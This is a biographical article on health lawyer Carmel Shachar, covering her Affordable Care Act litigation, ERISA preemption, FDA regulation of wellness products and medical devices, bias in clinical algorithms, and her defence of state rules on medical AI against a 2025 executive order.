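# Carmel Shachar: her career in health law and her work on medical AI

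## Education, legal training and first work on access to care

Carmel Shachar is a health lawyer and an assistant clinical professor at Harvard Law School, where she directs the Health Law and Policy Clinic, in which students do supervised legal work. According to her Harvard Law School profile, her scholarship deals mainly with access to care for vulnerable people, telehealth and digital health products, and public health ethics. She has also co-written proposals for US law to treat some medical AI systems less like devices and more like supervised or licensed clinicians.

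### Training and law firm practice

Shachar earned a BA in bioethics and religion at Wellesley College in 2007. In 2010 she completed a law degree and a master's in public health through Harvard's joint programme. In *Health, Equity, and the Law*, a spring 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, she said she had never considered medical school because she was interested in how people get care at all. An early internship at a New York organisation that ran seminars for people living with HIV had shaped that interest. The session on dealing with doctors and the health care system always stirred the strongest feelings.

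At Harvard, Shachar held a student fellowship at the Petrie-Flom Center, the law school's research centre for health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics, which she later ran. Her CV lists two journal articles from her student years, one on New Jersey lawsuits over "wrongful birth" and "wrongful life" and the other on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled the emergency contraceptive Plan B. After graduating, she clerked for a year in New Orleans for Judge Jacques Wiener of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

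From 2011 to 2014 she was an associate at the law firm Ropes & Gray in Boston. She advised health care clients on HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical information, and on the 2010 federal health reform law. She also defended hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid billing audits and helped vet health care companies, including makers of health information software, for private equity deals. For part of this time the firm lent her to a major medical device company as temporary senior counsel to a business unit. There she negotiated sales, rental and rebate contracts and checked marketing materials for legal risk.

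Marketing carries legal risk for such a company because US law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. A product other than a drug is a medical device, and so falls under the FDA, if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's claims are evidence of that purpose. A wristband sold as a sleep tracker may count as a general wellness product, a low-risk product for healthy living that the FDA mostly leaves alone. If the maker advertises that it detects sleep apnoea, the same wristband becomes a medical device. Software can also meet the definition without being part of a physical machine. The FDA calls such software "software as a medical device", its main category for clinical AI.

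The FDA regulates medical products and leaves the practice of medicine to the states. State boards license practitioners after tests and supervised training, and can restrict or withdraw a licence. State law also sets each profession's scope of practice, meaning which services its members may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. A doctor may therefore use a device in a way the FDA never reviewed, and answers to the state board and the courts for that choice.

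Injured patients sue mostly under state law. A malpractice claim alleges that a clinician or hospital provided care below the accepted standard, while a product liability claim alleges that a manufacturer's product or its warnings were defective. An AI system that diagnoses patients fits poorly into this scheme because it is a product doing work that states otherwise reserve for licensed people.

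### Putting the Affordable Care Act into practice

In 2014 Shachar returned to Harvard as a staff attorney at the Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation, which houses the clinic she now directs. She became a clinical instructor in 2015 and stayed until 2017. The Center advocates for people with low incomes who live with chronic illness or disability. She also taught a first-year reading group on the Affordable Care Act of 2010 with Robert Greenwald, a clinical professor who was then the Center's director.

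The ACA's main coverage provisions had just taken effect. Insurers could no longer turn away people who were already ill. States could extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to more residents. Those without coverage from an employer or the government could buy a private plan on an online exchange, often with a federal subsidy.

Shachar worked on what this meant for people with HIV and hepatitis C in southern states. She told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that she learned from patients and local groups which programmes were failing them and pressed state and federal regulators to fix the problems, then went back to explain what the government was building and how to use it. She said communities were rightly suspicious of outsiders who did a little and left, so she tried to let the communities set the agenda.

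Shachar coordinated a yearly multi-state analysis of the insurance plans on the exchanges, which the Center used for community training, national reports and advocacy with regulators. In March 2016 she presented the barriers to HIV treatment that people with exchange plans still faced in sixteen states. New treatments for hepatitis C had recently appeared, and she complained that insurers demanded needless prior authorisation and set medical criteria they could not justify. She also co-chaired national coalitions of health policy organisations, including the HIV Health Care Access Working Group.

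### Two briefs in defence of the Act

The same law was being challenged in court. Between January 2015 and February 2016, the Center filed amicus briefs in three Supreme Court cases. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, usually filed to tell the judges about facts or consequences that the parties may neglect.

*King v. Burwell* concerned the ACA's subsidies. Some states ran their own exchanges, and the federal government ran them for the others. An Internal Revenue Service rule made subsidies available on both kinds. Four individuals sued, arguing that the ACA allowed subsidies only on exchanges that states had set up. If they had won, people in 34 states would have lost their subsidies.

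According to Harvard Law School, 46 non-profit organisations signed the Center's brief, many of them HIV groups. Shachar lists it among her briefs, but the lead lawyer was Mark Fleming of WilmerHale, which prepared it with the Center. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Fleming, Johnston and Gargiulo argued from consequences and left the close reading of the statute to the government. They wrote that the ban on discriminatory insurance practices, the duty to hold insurance and the subsidies depended on one another. Without subsidies, many healthy people would drop out, premiums would rise, and more would leave, until mainly the sickest remained. They also cited Massachusetts, which had expanded coverage earlier, as evidence that wider insurance helps to control HIV. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, and the subsidies remained in every state, according to George Washington University's *King v. Burwell*.

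Shachar was counsel of record in *Zubik v. Burwell*, the lawyer formally responsible for the brief, and Greenwald worked on it with her. The ACA required employers' health plans to cover preventive services, including contraception, at no cost to the patient. Religious non-profits could opt out of paying for contraception by giving notice, and their employees would then get the coverage another way. Several objected that even giving notice made them complicit. They relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, under which the government may substantially burden religious exercise only if it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means.

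Shachar and Greenwald (2016) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae* for HIV, hepatitis C and other health organisations. They argued that the burden on employers was not substantial. Paying a salary also makes it possible for an employee to buy contraceptives, they reasoned, but the decision is hers. Drawing more on the Center's own work, they also argued that if employers could "edit" the benefits package on religious grounds, contraception would be only the first item removed, and screening for HIV or depression might follow. Harvard Law School reported at the time that the Center had already received reports of employers citing religion to avoid covering HIV drugs.

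The brief also explained why the government could not leave prevention to insurers. One in eight non-elderly Americans with employer coverage changed plans in 2010, so when an insurer paid for a screening test, the savings often went to a competitor.

In May 2016 the Court set aside the lower courts' judgments and sent the cases back so that the parties could look for a compromise. It said expressly that it was taking no view on the merits.

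### *Gobeille* and the reach of federal law

The third case, *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*, was decided on preemption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces conflicting state law. Shachar has written about preemption ever since, and it is also central to her recent work on state AI laws. Sometimes a court has to infer that Congress meant to displace state law. The American Medical Association's *ERISA Express Preemption* (2026) defines express preemption as cases where the federal statute itself declares that it supersedes state laws. Its example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the statute at issue in *Gobeille*.

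Congress wrote ERISA chiefly with pensions in mind, but the law also covers other employee benefits, including health coverage. It sets minimum standards for benefit plans and displaces all state laws that "relate to" them, so that a company with staff in many states can run one plan under one set of rules. ERISA governs the self-funded plans of many employers, especially large ones, who pay their workers' medical claims out of their own money and hire an insurer only to do the paperwork. In *ERISA as a roadblock for states implementing health policy* (2024), a slide presentation, Shachar noted that 65 percent of workers with employer coverage were in plans at least partly self-funded in 2022. States therefore cannot freely regulate a large part of their own insurance markets.

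Vermont required every health insurer, including self-funded plans, to send its claims data to a state database. These all-payer claims databases show which treatments patients receive and how much the treatments cost, whoever pays. Liberty Mutual, which funded its own employees' plan, refused to comply. Shachar was counsel of record for the Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation and seventeen professors of law, policy and health services research, who supported Vermont. Their Supreme Court brief described the research that depended on these databases and argued that no other data source could replace them, according to the Center's *CHLPI Files Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court*.

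On 1 March 2016, six Supreme Court justices ruled against her side and for Liberty Mutual, with Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor dissenting, according to the Court's docket, *No. 14-181* (2014). Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that reporting and record-keeping are central to running a benefit plan, and that different rules in different states could create wasteful costs. Ginsburg replied that the two sets of reports had different purposes, since ERISA's reports are used to check whether a plan is financially sound and Vermont wanted to study the quality and price of care.

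The majority's reasoning is weakest where it relies on what "could" happen. Ronald Mann, a law professor who covered the case for SCOTUSblog, pointed out in *Opinion analysis* that Vermont asked for data in a standard format that the insurer already used, so the costs were hypothetical. Shachar makes the same criticism in her slides. She argues that earlier cases asked whether a state law disrupted uniform plans as it stood, and that this was the first time the Court struck one down for problems that might come later. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, suggested that the federal Department of Labor could instead require the reports itself. Mann doubted that this would be easy, since insurers could answer that the Court had just found the state databases preempted.

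While the case was pending, Shachar and the physician and editor Gregory Curfman had warned in *Supreme Court Scrutinizes All-Payer Claims Databases* (2016) that it could have serious consequences for health services research. With two co-authors, they discussed the ruling in a 2018 book chapter, *Potential Roadblocks in Health Care Big Data Collection*. After the ruling, some states asked employers to hand over the data voluntarily, but Shachar reports that many employers and administrators declined because they feared breaching confidentiality agreements or privacy laws. Research that the APCD Council summarises in *The All‐Payer Claims Database After the Gobeille Supreme Court Decision* found that the databases were less complete after the ruling and may therefore understate the risk of opioid overdose. In August 2020 Shachar, the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen and Sara Gerke called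 for a second look at *Gobeille* so that claims data could help in the response to COVID-19.

The Court did take a narrower view that December, in *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association*. Arkansas had barred pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run drug coverage for health plans, from paying pharmacies less for drugs than the pharmacies had paid. The justices unanimously upheld the law. Sotomayor, now writing for the Court, treated it as cost regulation, like a New York hospital surcharge that the Court had allowed in the 1990s.

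Shachar and Cohen welcomed the decision but thought it only restored the earlier position. In a post quoted at length in PNHP's *Rutledge further demonstrates need for ERISA reform*, they wrote that *Gobeille* remained good law and that Congress still needed to redraw the boundary. Two other law professors, Erin Fuse Brown and Elizabeth McCuskey, were more hopeful in a companion post. They thought *Rutledge* left states wide room to regulate health care prices, though they too wanted Congress to act. The two readings are compatible, because a state law that caps prices is more likely to survive an ERISA challenge than one that requires reports or dictates what a plan must cover.

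Two older cases in Shachar's slides show how fine the line can be. Maryland told very large employers to spend at least eight percent of payroll on health care or pay the difference to the state. The Fourth Circuit struck the law down, reasoning that no sensible employer would choose to pay the state and get nothing for it, so the law in effect dictated the employer's health plan. San Francisco also required employers to contribute to health care but let them decide how to spend the money, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its ordinance.

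Shachar presented this history to state officials who were planning reforms, including a Washington State advisory committee (FTAC 2023). By 2024 she thought Congress was unlikely to fix the problem and favoured waivers. A state could ask the Secretary of Labor to lift ERISA preemption for a particular health measure, much as states already seek waivers of Medicaid rules, while pensions and other benefits would stay under uniform federal law. She cautioned that a waiver would depend on who held power in Washington. She also noted that the courts might still have the final say on what ERISA displaces, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

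## Running the Petrie-Flom Center and turning to medical technology, 2017-2023

Shachar, a former student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, was its executive director from 2017 until 2023, when she returned to direct the clinic. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, had founded the Center in 2005, when health law was still a minor subject at most law schools. Shachar recalled in *Building a Home for Health Law* (2026), a joint interview with two colleagues in The Practice, that she never applied to some great law schools because nobody on their faculties worked on health law.

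### How the Center works

Sponsors pay for the Center's projects on particular topics, and research fellows work on them. Students from across Harvard compete for one-year fellowships, during which they do their own study and write for the Center's blog, Bill of Health. The Center holds an annual conference on a single theme, and the papers often become a book.

I. Glenn Cohen was one of the Center's first fellows, became faculty co-director in 2009 and was later named faculty director. He also holds a chair at the law school and is a deputy dean. He leads the Center's scholarship, while Shachar ran the organisation. According to her CV, she raised money, designed research projects, planned conferences and supervised staff and fellows. Their roles overlapped in research, and they wrote many papers together.

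They also edited books together. Shachar co-edited volumes on transparency in health care (2019), disability (2020), consumer genetic testing (2020), medical devices (2022) and COVID-19 (2023), and two more appeared after she left. Editors choose the contributors and introduce the material, but the arguments in the chapters are the contributors' own. In the 2024 volume on diagnosis at home, for example, David Simon and Aaron Kesselheim wrote the chapter *Physician and Device Manufacturer Tort Liability for Remote Patient Monitoring Devices*.

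Shachar co-edited *The Future of Medical Device Regulation* (2022), the volume closest to her later work on AI, with Cohen, Timo Minssen of the University of Copenhagen, W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan and Christopher Robertson of Boston University. Its part on *Designing Medical Device Regulations* includes *Digital Home Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a chapter on safety, liability and consent.

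Shachar set up an advisory board and a programme for affiliated researchers, and built up the Center's podcast and virtual events. In 2019 she launched a roundtable for general counsels, the chief lawyers of hospitals, insurers and biotechnology companies. They met privately twice a year, according to Harvard Law School's *Health care general counsels explore pressing health policy and legal issues*. The meetings help the Center choose research topics, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Office of the General Counsel Roundtable* explains.

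In November 2019 the lawyers discussed whether AI should count as a tool or a decision-maker, and whether a hospital that brings in an AI system is buying a product or in some sense making a "hire". Shachar pursued a similar idea in a 2022 article that compares autonomous AI with nurse practitioners. Cohen asked whether doctors need to be able to explain how an algorithm reaches its result, and what difference that would make to liability and informed consent.

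During the pandemic, the Center held public discussions on rationing ventilators, masks and vaccines. Shachar told The Practice that people in state government had found the materials very helpful while they worked out their response. From 2020 to 2023 she also sat on a research ethics board at the company Advarra, where she checked that consent forms were in plain language.

### From the AI project to diagnosis at home

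The Center was about to launch its Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law when Shachar arrived in 2017. Precision medicine uses genetics and predictive algorithms to work out which treatment will suit a particular patient. She told The Practice that the project was one of the first legal studies of how health care was using AI, and that the Center was a year or two ahead of everybody else. Sara Gerke, a research fellow in medicine, AI and law at the Center, became one of her most frequent co-authors.

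In 2020 the pandemic moved much of this technology into people's homes. Medicare began to pay for far more video visits, and the federal government stopped penalising clinicians who used ordinary video apps in good faith. Shachar, Jaclyn Engel and Glyn Elwyn wrote in JAMA about the regulatory and privacy questions that telehealth would raise once the emergency ended. State licensing was one obstacle, since a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. Shachar returned to this problem in a 2021 paper with Amar Gupta and Gali Katznelson on modernising medical licensure for telemedicine.

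Two more papers from 2020 dealt with monitoring. Gerke, Shachar, Peter Chai and Cohen wrote in *Nature Medicine* about the regulation, safety and privacy of home monitoring technologies. Shachar, Gerke and Eli Adashi set out ethical requirements for using AI for surveillance during pandemics. Consent is harder to rely on in surveillance, which collects data about individuals to protect everyone else, than in home monitoring, which mainly serves the person at home. In a separate piece on digital contact tracing in May 2020, Shachar warned against a patchwork of privacy rules.

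The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US government and public on health, published a paper that year on AI in health settings outside the hospital and clinic. Its eleven authors included Shachar and Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida who later worked with Shachar on voice assistants.

In 2021 the Center started its Diagnosing in the Home initiative with funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. In *Regulating the Future of Precision Medicine*, a fall 2022 interview in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, Shachar said that telehealth works best for people who already have a diagnosis and a doctor. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes may have no doctor who would think to order the blood test. She worried that the growth of telehealth would not benefit such people, particularly people of colour, whom the medical system had often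 failed before.

### Wellness product or medical device

Many of the products that might help such patients are sold for general wellness, which keeps them outside the FDA's device rules. Simon, then the Center's research fellow in digital home health, studied this problem with Shachar and Cohen.

Under the FDA guidance then in force, a wellness product could mention a disease only in connection with a healthy lifestyle. The maker of a diet app could advertise that a balanced diet "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes. If the maker claimed that the app helped prevent diabetes, the app was a medical device.

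The amount of review a device gets depends on its risk. Most low-risk devices need none. Moderate-risk devices usually need 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices usually need premarket approval, a much fuller review of safety and effectiveness. Only about one percent of the devices that reach the market each year go through premarket approval, according to *Diagnosing in the Home* (Simon, Shachar and colleagues, 2023).

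A single watch can have both medical and non-medical features. Fitbit obtained 510(k) clearance for an app that records the heart's electrical activity. The company also offered readings of skin temperature and blood oxygen, which it told users not to rely on for medical purposes.

Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022), in *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*, described how companies use this division as a business strategy. A company first sells a wellness product without FDA review and collects data from its users, which it uses to improve the product and find out whether there is a market for a medical version. It can then apply to the FDA for the medical version while still selling the wellness one. Companies have long used disclaimers to avoid FDA regulation, but their involvement with a product usually ended when they sold it. With an app, the company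 keeps collecting data and changing the product after the sale.

Happify, for example, offered an app with activities for mental wellbeing. After the FDA relaxed its rules for digital psychiatric products during the pandemic, the company launched a prescription product for depression and anxiety.

The authors did not think this was necessarily bad. Small companies often cannot afford FDA review before they have customers, so strict rules for every wellness product would favour firms like Apple and Google. Patients may gain too, because insurers are more likely to pay for a medical device. But more products will be unsafe or not work. A company could also use a free app to build a large network of patients and therapists, then set prices that keep competitors out.

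Apps that change gradually are especially hard to regulate. The first version of Epi & Me, an app for people with epilepsy, was little more than a diary of seizures and medication. The second added a seizure detection algorithm and could send reports to a doctor. The authors compared this to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of which added grain of sand makes a heap. No single update may be large enough to make the app a medical device, and by the time the FDA can act, users may already have been exposed to most of the risk.

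They considered several remedies. The FDA was testing a "precertification" programme, in which it vetted software companies with a good record and could then review their products more lightly. That suits established firms better than start-ups, which have no record. They suggested monitoring start-ups that expect to seek FDA review later, or rewarding companies that declare this intention early. But they declined to say how much regulation would be right, so the paper is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for deciding how much to regulate.

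Shachar sounded more worried in the undergraduate interview. She said that people who buy something to count their coughs or track their heart rate may think they are getting a medical device, with guarantees of safety and effectiveness that wellness products lack. In a separate 2022 JAMA article, she, Simon and Cohen urged the FDA to work with the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies, according to FDAnews' *FDA Urged to Work With Other Agencies in Regulating At-Home Diagnostics*. The Commission can act against deceptive advertising whether or not the product is a medical device.

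### A speaker that listens for dementia

*Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) explores the problem through an invented case set in 2030. Janice is 77 and lives alone. Her daughter Maggie, who works in another city, buys her a smart speaker that checks her speech for early signs of cognitive impairment. Over the next year, the speaker alerts Maggie that Janice's speech has changed and that Janice repeats questions. Maggie takes a printed "speech report" to Janice's doctor, who refers Janice to a neurologist.

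The company could sell the speaker as a wellness product if it claimed only to track speech patterns to make users aware of their mental acuity. The FDA would not check whether it works, and the doctor would have little idea how much to trust the report. HIPAA would probably not protect the recordings either, because it covers health care providers and insurers but usually not companies that sell voice assistants.

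If the company claimed that the speaker helps diagnose cognitive impairment, it would be selling a medical device. FDA review would give Janice more assurance, but only for the use the FDA had reviewed. The authors imagine a device for people aged 80 to 100 who live in households of one or two and leave it on all the time. Janice would be too young for it. The device might also misclassify someone who has trouble hearing it as confused.

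A false warning might cause distress and needless tests, or help persuade a court to appoint a guardian, who could take over Janice's decisions about her money, medical care and where she lives. If the speaker missed a real decline, she might go without care or lose her savings to a scam.

Janice might sue the manufacturer over a defect in the speaker or an inadequate warning. Whether she could do so depends partly on how it reached the market, as Simon and colleagues explained in *Diagnosing in the Home*:

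- **Wellness product:** federal law does not block her state-law claims. The company would point to its disclaimers, and she would still have to prove that the speaker was defective and caused the harm.
- **Device with 510(k) clearance:** she could generally sue over a defect under state law. She could not sue merely because the company had broken FDA rules.
- **Device with premarket approval:** federal law expressly preempts many claims, as long as the company has complied with the FDA's requirements.

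So the maker of the speaker that had the least review before sale would be the most open to lawsuits afterwards. That gives Janice some protection, but she could sue only after she was harmed, and the lawsuit may cost more than she could recover.

Her doctor could be liable too. A malpractice claim might allege that he ignored a report that a careful doctor would have followed up, or that he trusted a false report without doing his own tests. It is unclear what a careful doctor would do with data from an unreviewed consumer product. In *Unsettled Liability Issues for "Prediagnostic" Wearables and Health-Related Products*, Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022) described the law as murky for patients, physicians and manufacturers.

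The Alexa paper also raised a problem with consent. Janice needs to agree to the monitoring before her mind declines, but nobody may know that the decline has begun until the speaker detects it. She may also forget that it is listening. The speaker records other people too, and in the story it picks up a care worker shouting at her, followed by loud bangs. In fourteen states, anyone who learns that an elderly person is suffering neglect has to report it, and this duty might apply to the company.

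The authors doubted that the FDA had the staff or legal authority to oversee all such products, and put more hope in product design. A speaker could show a light when it is monitoring, remind users how the company may use their data, and let them turn off the cognitive tracking but keep the music. These features are sensible, but the authors also wanted to require companies to provide them, so a regulator would still have to enforce the proposal.

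### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA has since widened the wellness category. On 6 January 2026 it replaced its 2019 guidance with *General Wellness* (2026). The basic test remains the same, but wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability can now count as wellness products if they do not pierce the skin and the maker offers the readings only for wellness purposes. The maker must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised medical device or use it to guide treatment. The maker must also have validated any numbers that look like those doctors use.

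In July 2025 the FDA sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter over its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the new guidance as a step back from that position. The FDA's examples now include a wristband that reports blood pressure along with sleep and pulse. A glucose monitor with tiny needles still falls outside the policy because it pierces the skin. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes the change to a shift in what the agency considers low risk.

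A wellness product may also tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or provide continuing alerts meant to manage a condition. Janice's speaker might therefore qualify if it reported only changes in "mental acuity", which the FDA lists as a wellness purpose, and suggested a check-up. If the company advertised that the speaker detects cognitive impairment, the speaker would be a device, even if it ran the same software and made the same mistakes.

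The guidance is not binding, and the FDA states that inclusion in the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. With more products classed as wellness products, buyers will have to rely more on manufacturers' own testing and on the threat of lawsuits.

### Bias in algorithms and devices

FDA review does not ensure that a device works equally well for everyone. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light passing through the finger. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin, so a clinician may miss a dangerously low oxygen level. In early 2023, Shachar, Annabel Kupke and Robertson examined in JAMA whether this difference in accuracy could violate federal antidiscrimination law. In the previous issue, Shachar and Gerke had written about preventing bias and discrimination in clinical algorithms, the formulas and software that help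 clinicians decide on care.

The main law here is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including those at most hospitals. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a rule to make clear that the ban covers decisions made with clinical algorithms.

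The final rule of May 2024 applies to "patient care decision support tools", from AI systems to simple flowcharts. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The department gave them until May 2025 to comply. The duty falls on those who use a tool, although its developer usually knows more about how it works. Checking inputs also misses some problems, such as pulse oximeters, which do not use race as an input but can still give less accurate readings for Black patients.

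Shachar's favourite example in the undergraduate interview was an algorithm studied by the physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer. It was meant to find patients who needed extra help, and it used past spending as a measure of illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Shachar said that algorithms have no discriminatory intent, but biased data will produce biased results.

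She did not think any single measure would solve this. She suggested that the FDA or the health department might review clinical algorithms for bias, that hospitals might have a legal duty to evaluate the ones they buy, and that patients might have a right to sue. Without such pressure, she said, developers who have a reason to show results have no particular reason to make them fair. Her suggestions would spread responsibility more widely than the 2024 rule does, though hospitals would need access to developers' data to evaluate a product properly.

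More recently she has worked on sex and gender. Harvard Law School lists among her publications a 2026 *Health Affairs* study by Seetha Davis, Ann Caroline Danielsen, Ivan Yi-Fan Hsiao and others on how far clinical algorithms in different specialties include these variables. Removing them is not always the right solution. The standard equation for kidney function uses sex because men have more muscle on average, which affects the blood test. But for a transgender patient on hormone treatment, both the male and female versions of the equation may be inaccurate.

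## Directing the Health Law and Policy Clinic and defending state AI rules, since 2023

In April 2023 Harvard Law School announced that Shachar would become an assistant clinical professor and direct its Health Law and Policy Clinic from 1 July. The clinic is part of the Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation, where she had worked on the Affordable Care Act until 2017. Susannah Baruch, who had led several reproductive health organisations, succeeded her as executive director of the Petrie-Flom Center. Shachar told Harvard Law School that Baruch's expertise would be especially useful after *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion.

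At Petrie-Flom, Shachar had mostly organised research, events and fellowships. In a law school clinic, students work on real legal and policy matters under the supervision of experienced lawyers. "Our students are not window dressing on our projects," she told Harvard Law School soon after she arrived. Some students argue parts of the Center's cases before federal judges.

### The clinic's work

The clinic helps lower-income people get treatment, brings lawsuits against discrimination in health care, and works on the social conditions that affect health. Students might advise doctors on using telehealth to reach breast cancer survivors, or work with hepatitis C patient groups so that people leaving prison can get their medication.

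When she arrived, Shachar said that policymakers, mostly in the states, were increasingly deciding which care people could have, and that doctors and patients should make those decisions instead. She cited limits on HIV prevention, substance use treatment, gender-affirming care and reproductive care, and wanted the clinic to push back.

She also started a reproductive rights programme at the clinic. Many abortion bans make it a crime to provide an abortion, so obstetricians need to know how to meet their professional duties without being prosecuted. The clinic planned to advise them, help defend providers who were sued under the bans, and work with the organisations that run legal hotlines. It would also work on access to maternity care and the prosecution of pregnant women who use drugs. Shachar had already written about the privacy of abortion records, and she sat on the ethics committee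 of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, according to Harvard Law School.

In spring 2025 Shachar was working with a team from Johns Hopkins University on telehealth across state lines. State licensing was still an obstacle because the law treats a video visit as taking place where the patient is. She told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that lawmakers could just as well decide that it takes place where the doctor is. The team was still at the stage of holding discussions in Washington about how the federal government could open up access for patients in clinical trials, patients with rare diseases and those in palliative care, for whom the right specialist may well be in another state.

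She had no ready answer to how much insurers should pay for telehealth. A doctor who works from home has lower costs, which is a reason to pay less for a video visit. But most doctors still have to see some patients in person, and if the rates are too low to cover the cost of an office, they may stop offering telehealth.

In 2026 Shachar published an article on the Rural Health Transformation Program with Heather Howard, a former New Jersey health commissioner who teaches at Princeton. The programme gives states $50 billion over five years to improve rural health care. Congress created it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 because of concerns that the Act would otherwise harm rural patients and providers, according to King & Spalding's *The Rural Health Transformation Program* (2026). All fifty states applied, and the federal government announced their shares on 29 December 2025.

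An earlier version of the same Act would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress removed that provision, but an executive order revived the idea. Shachar's next article on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was about that order.

### The argument for state rules on medical AI

Shachar wrote this article, a Viewpoint in JAMA, with Cohen and two new co-authors, David Blumenthal and Nicole Huberfeld. Blumenthal is a physician who ran the federal government's health information technology programme under President Obama. Huberfeld is a law professor at Boston University who studies how federal and state governments share power over health care.

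In *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) begin by pointing out that federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects patients' care, although roughly two-thirds of physicians in a survey they cite said they used AI. Some of this AI falls outside the FDA's device rules. For example, an insurer's software for deciding whether to pay for an operation is not normally a medical device, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

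States have begun to fill this gap with their own rules on whether and how clinicians and companies may use medical AI. Legislators in every state introduced an AI bill in 2025. On 11 December that year, President Trump signed an order that, in the authors' words, "purports to undo most state legislation" on AI and discourages states from passing more. Congress had twice considered limiting state AI laws, first with the ten-year moratorium and then in the annual defence bill, but removed the provision each time before the bill became law.

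The paper also considers the merits of letting states experiment with health care regulation. Massachusetts, for instance, expanded health coverage before the ACA did so nationally. State experiments also matter for Shachar's 2025 proposal to license clinical AI, which borrows from how states license clinicians.

Shachar does not prefer one level of government on principle. She defends state AI rules, but in her other work at the clinic she opposes state restrictions on treatment and looks to the federal government for help with telehealth. She told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that the best legal choice is the one that gives the most people access to care. That standard is harder to apply to AI, because a strict state rule could protect patients from a bad product but also keep a useful one from them.

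### What the executive order does

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) argues that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on that list would lose some of the remaining money from a federal broadband programme. Every federal agency also had to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its own discretionary grants.

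The order also assigns tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission is to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

The order does not mention health care, but this last instruction could matter a great deal for medical AI. Suppose a state required the developer of the algorithm that Obermeyer studied to correct its ratings of Black patients. The state could argue that the correction made the output more accurate, while the developer could argue that it altered a true prediction of spending.

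The order exempts child safety and a few other subjects from preemption, but these exemptions apply only to the legislation that White House advisers are to draft and do not bind the task force.

The Viewpoint's phrase "purports to undo" is a little too strong. As the law firm Baker Botts points out, the order directs federal agencies to take steps that might later preempt or invalidate state laws, but does not itself do either. This makes the order easier to defend, since a judge may find nothing to strike down until an agency acts on it.

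The legal basis for those later steps is weak. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that state law ordinarily stays in force unless Congress has passed a law that displaces it or a court finds that it conflicts with a valid federal law. The Justice Department can enforce federal laws but cannot create them by suing. Conditions on federal grants also need authority from Congress, and they must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. A state's rules on medical AI have no obvious connection to laying broadband cables.

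The administration's other main argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that the Constitution bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike fails only if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In the early years of the internet, a federal court struck down a New York law partly because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York. The essay argues that companies can now adapt their products to each state, especially health insurers, which have long worked under separate state rules.

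### Insurers and the case for a national standard

In February 2026 Shachar discussed the order with KFF Health News, a non-profit newsroom, for an article about state limits on AI in health insurance. She said that the power to preempt generally comes from Congress, which had twice declined to use it against state AI laws. She said a challenge to the order would be "very likely to succeed" under the existing understanding of federalism. Congress's refusal makes it harder for the president to claim that Congress has authorised his actions, though it does not by itself protect state laws.

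In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI, and Illinois and California did so in 2024, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Many of these laws deal with prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that a doctor needs before treating a patient. Journalists had reported that insurers used algorithms to deny requests and claims quickly, with little review by a doctor. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that his company never uses AI for denials. The American Medical Association supports state rules that make insurers more accountable for these tools.

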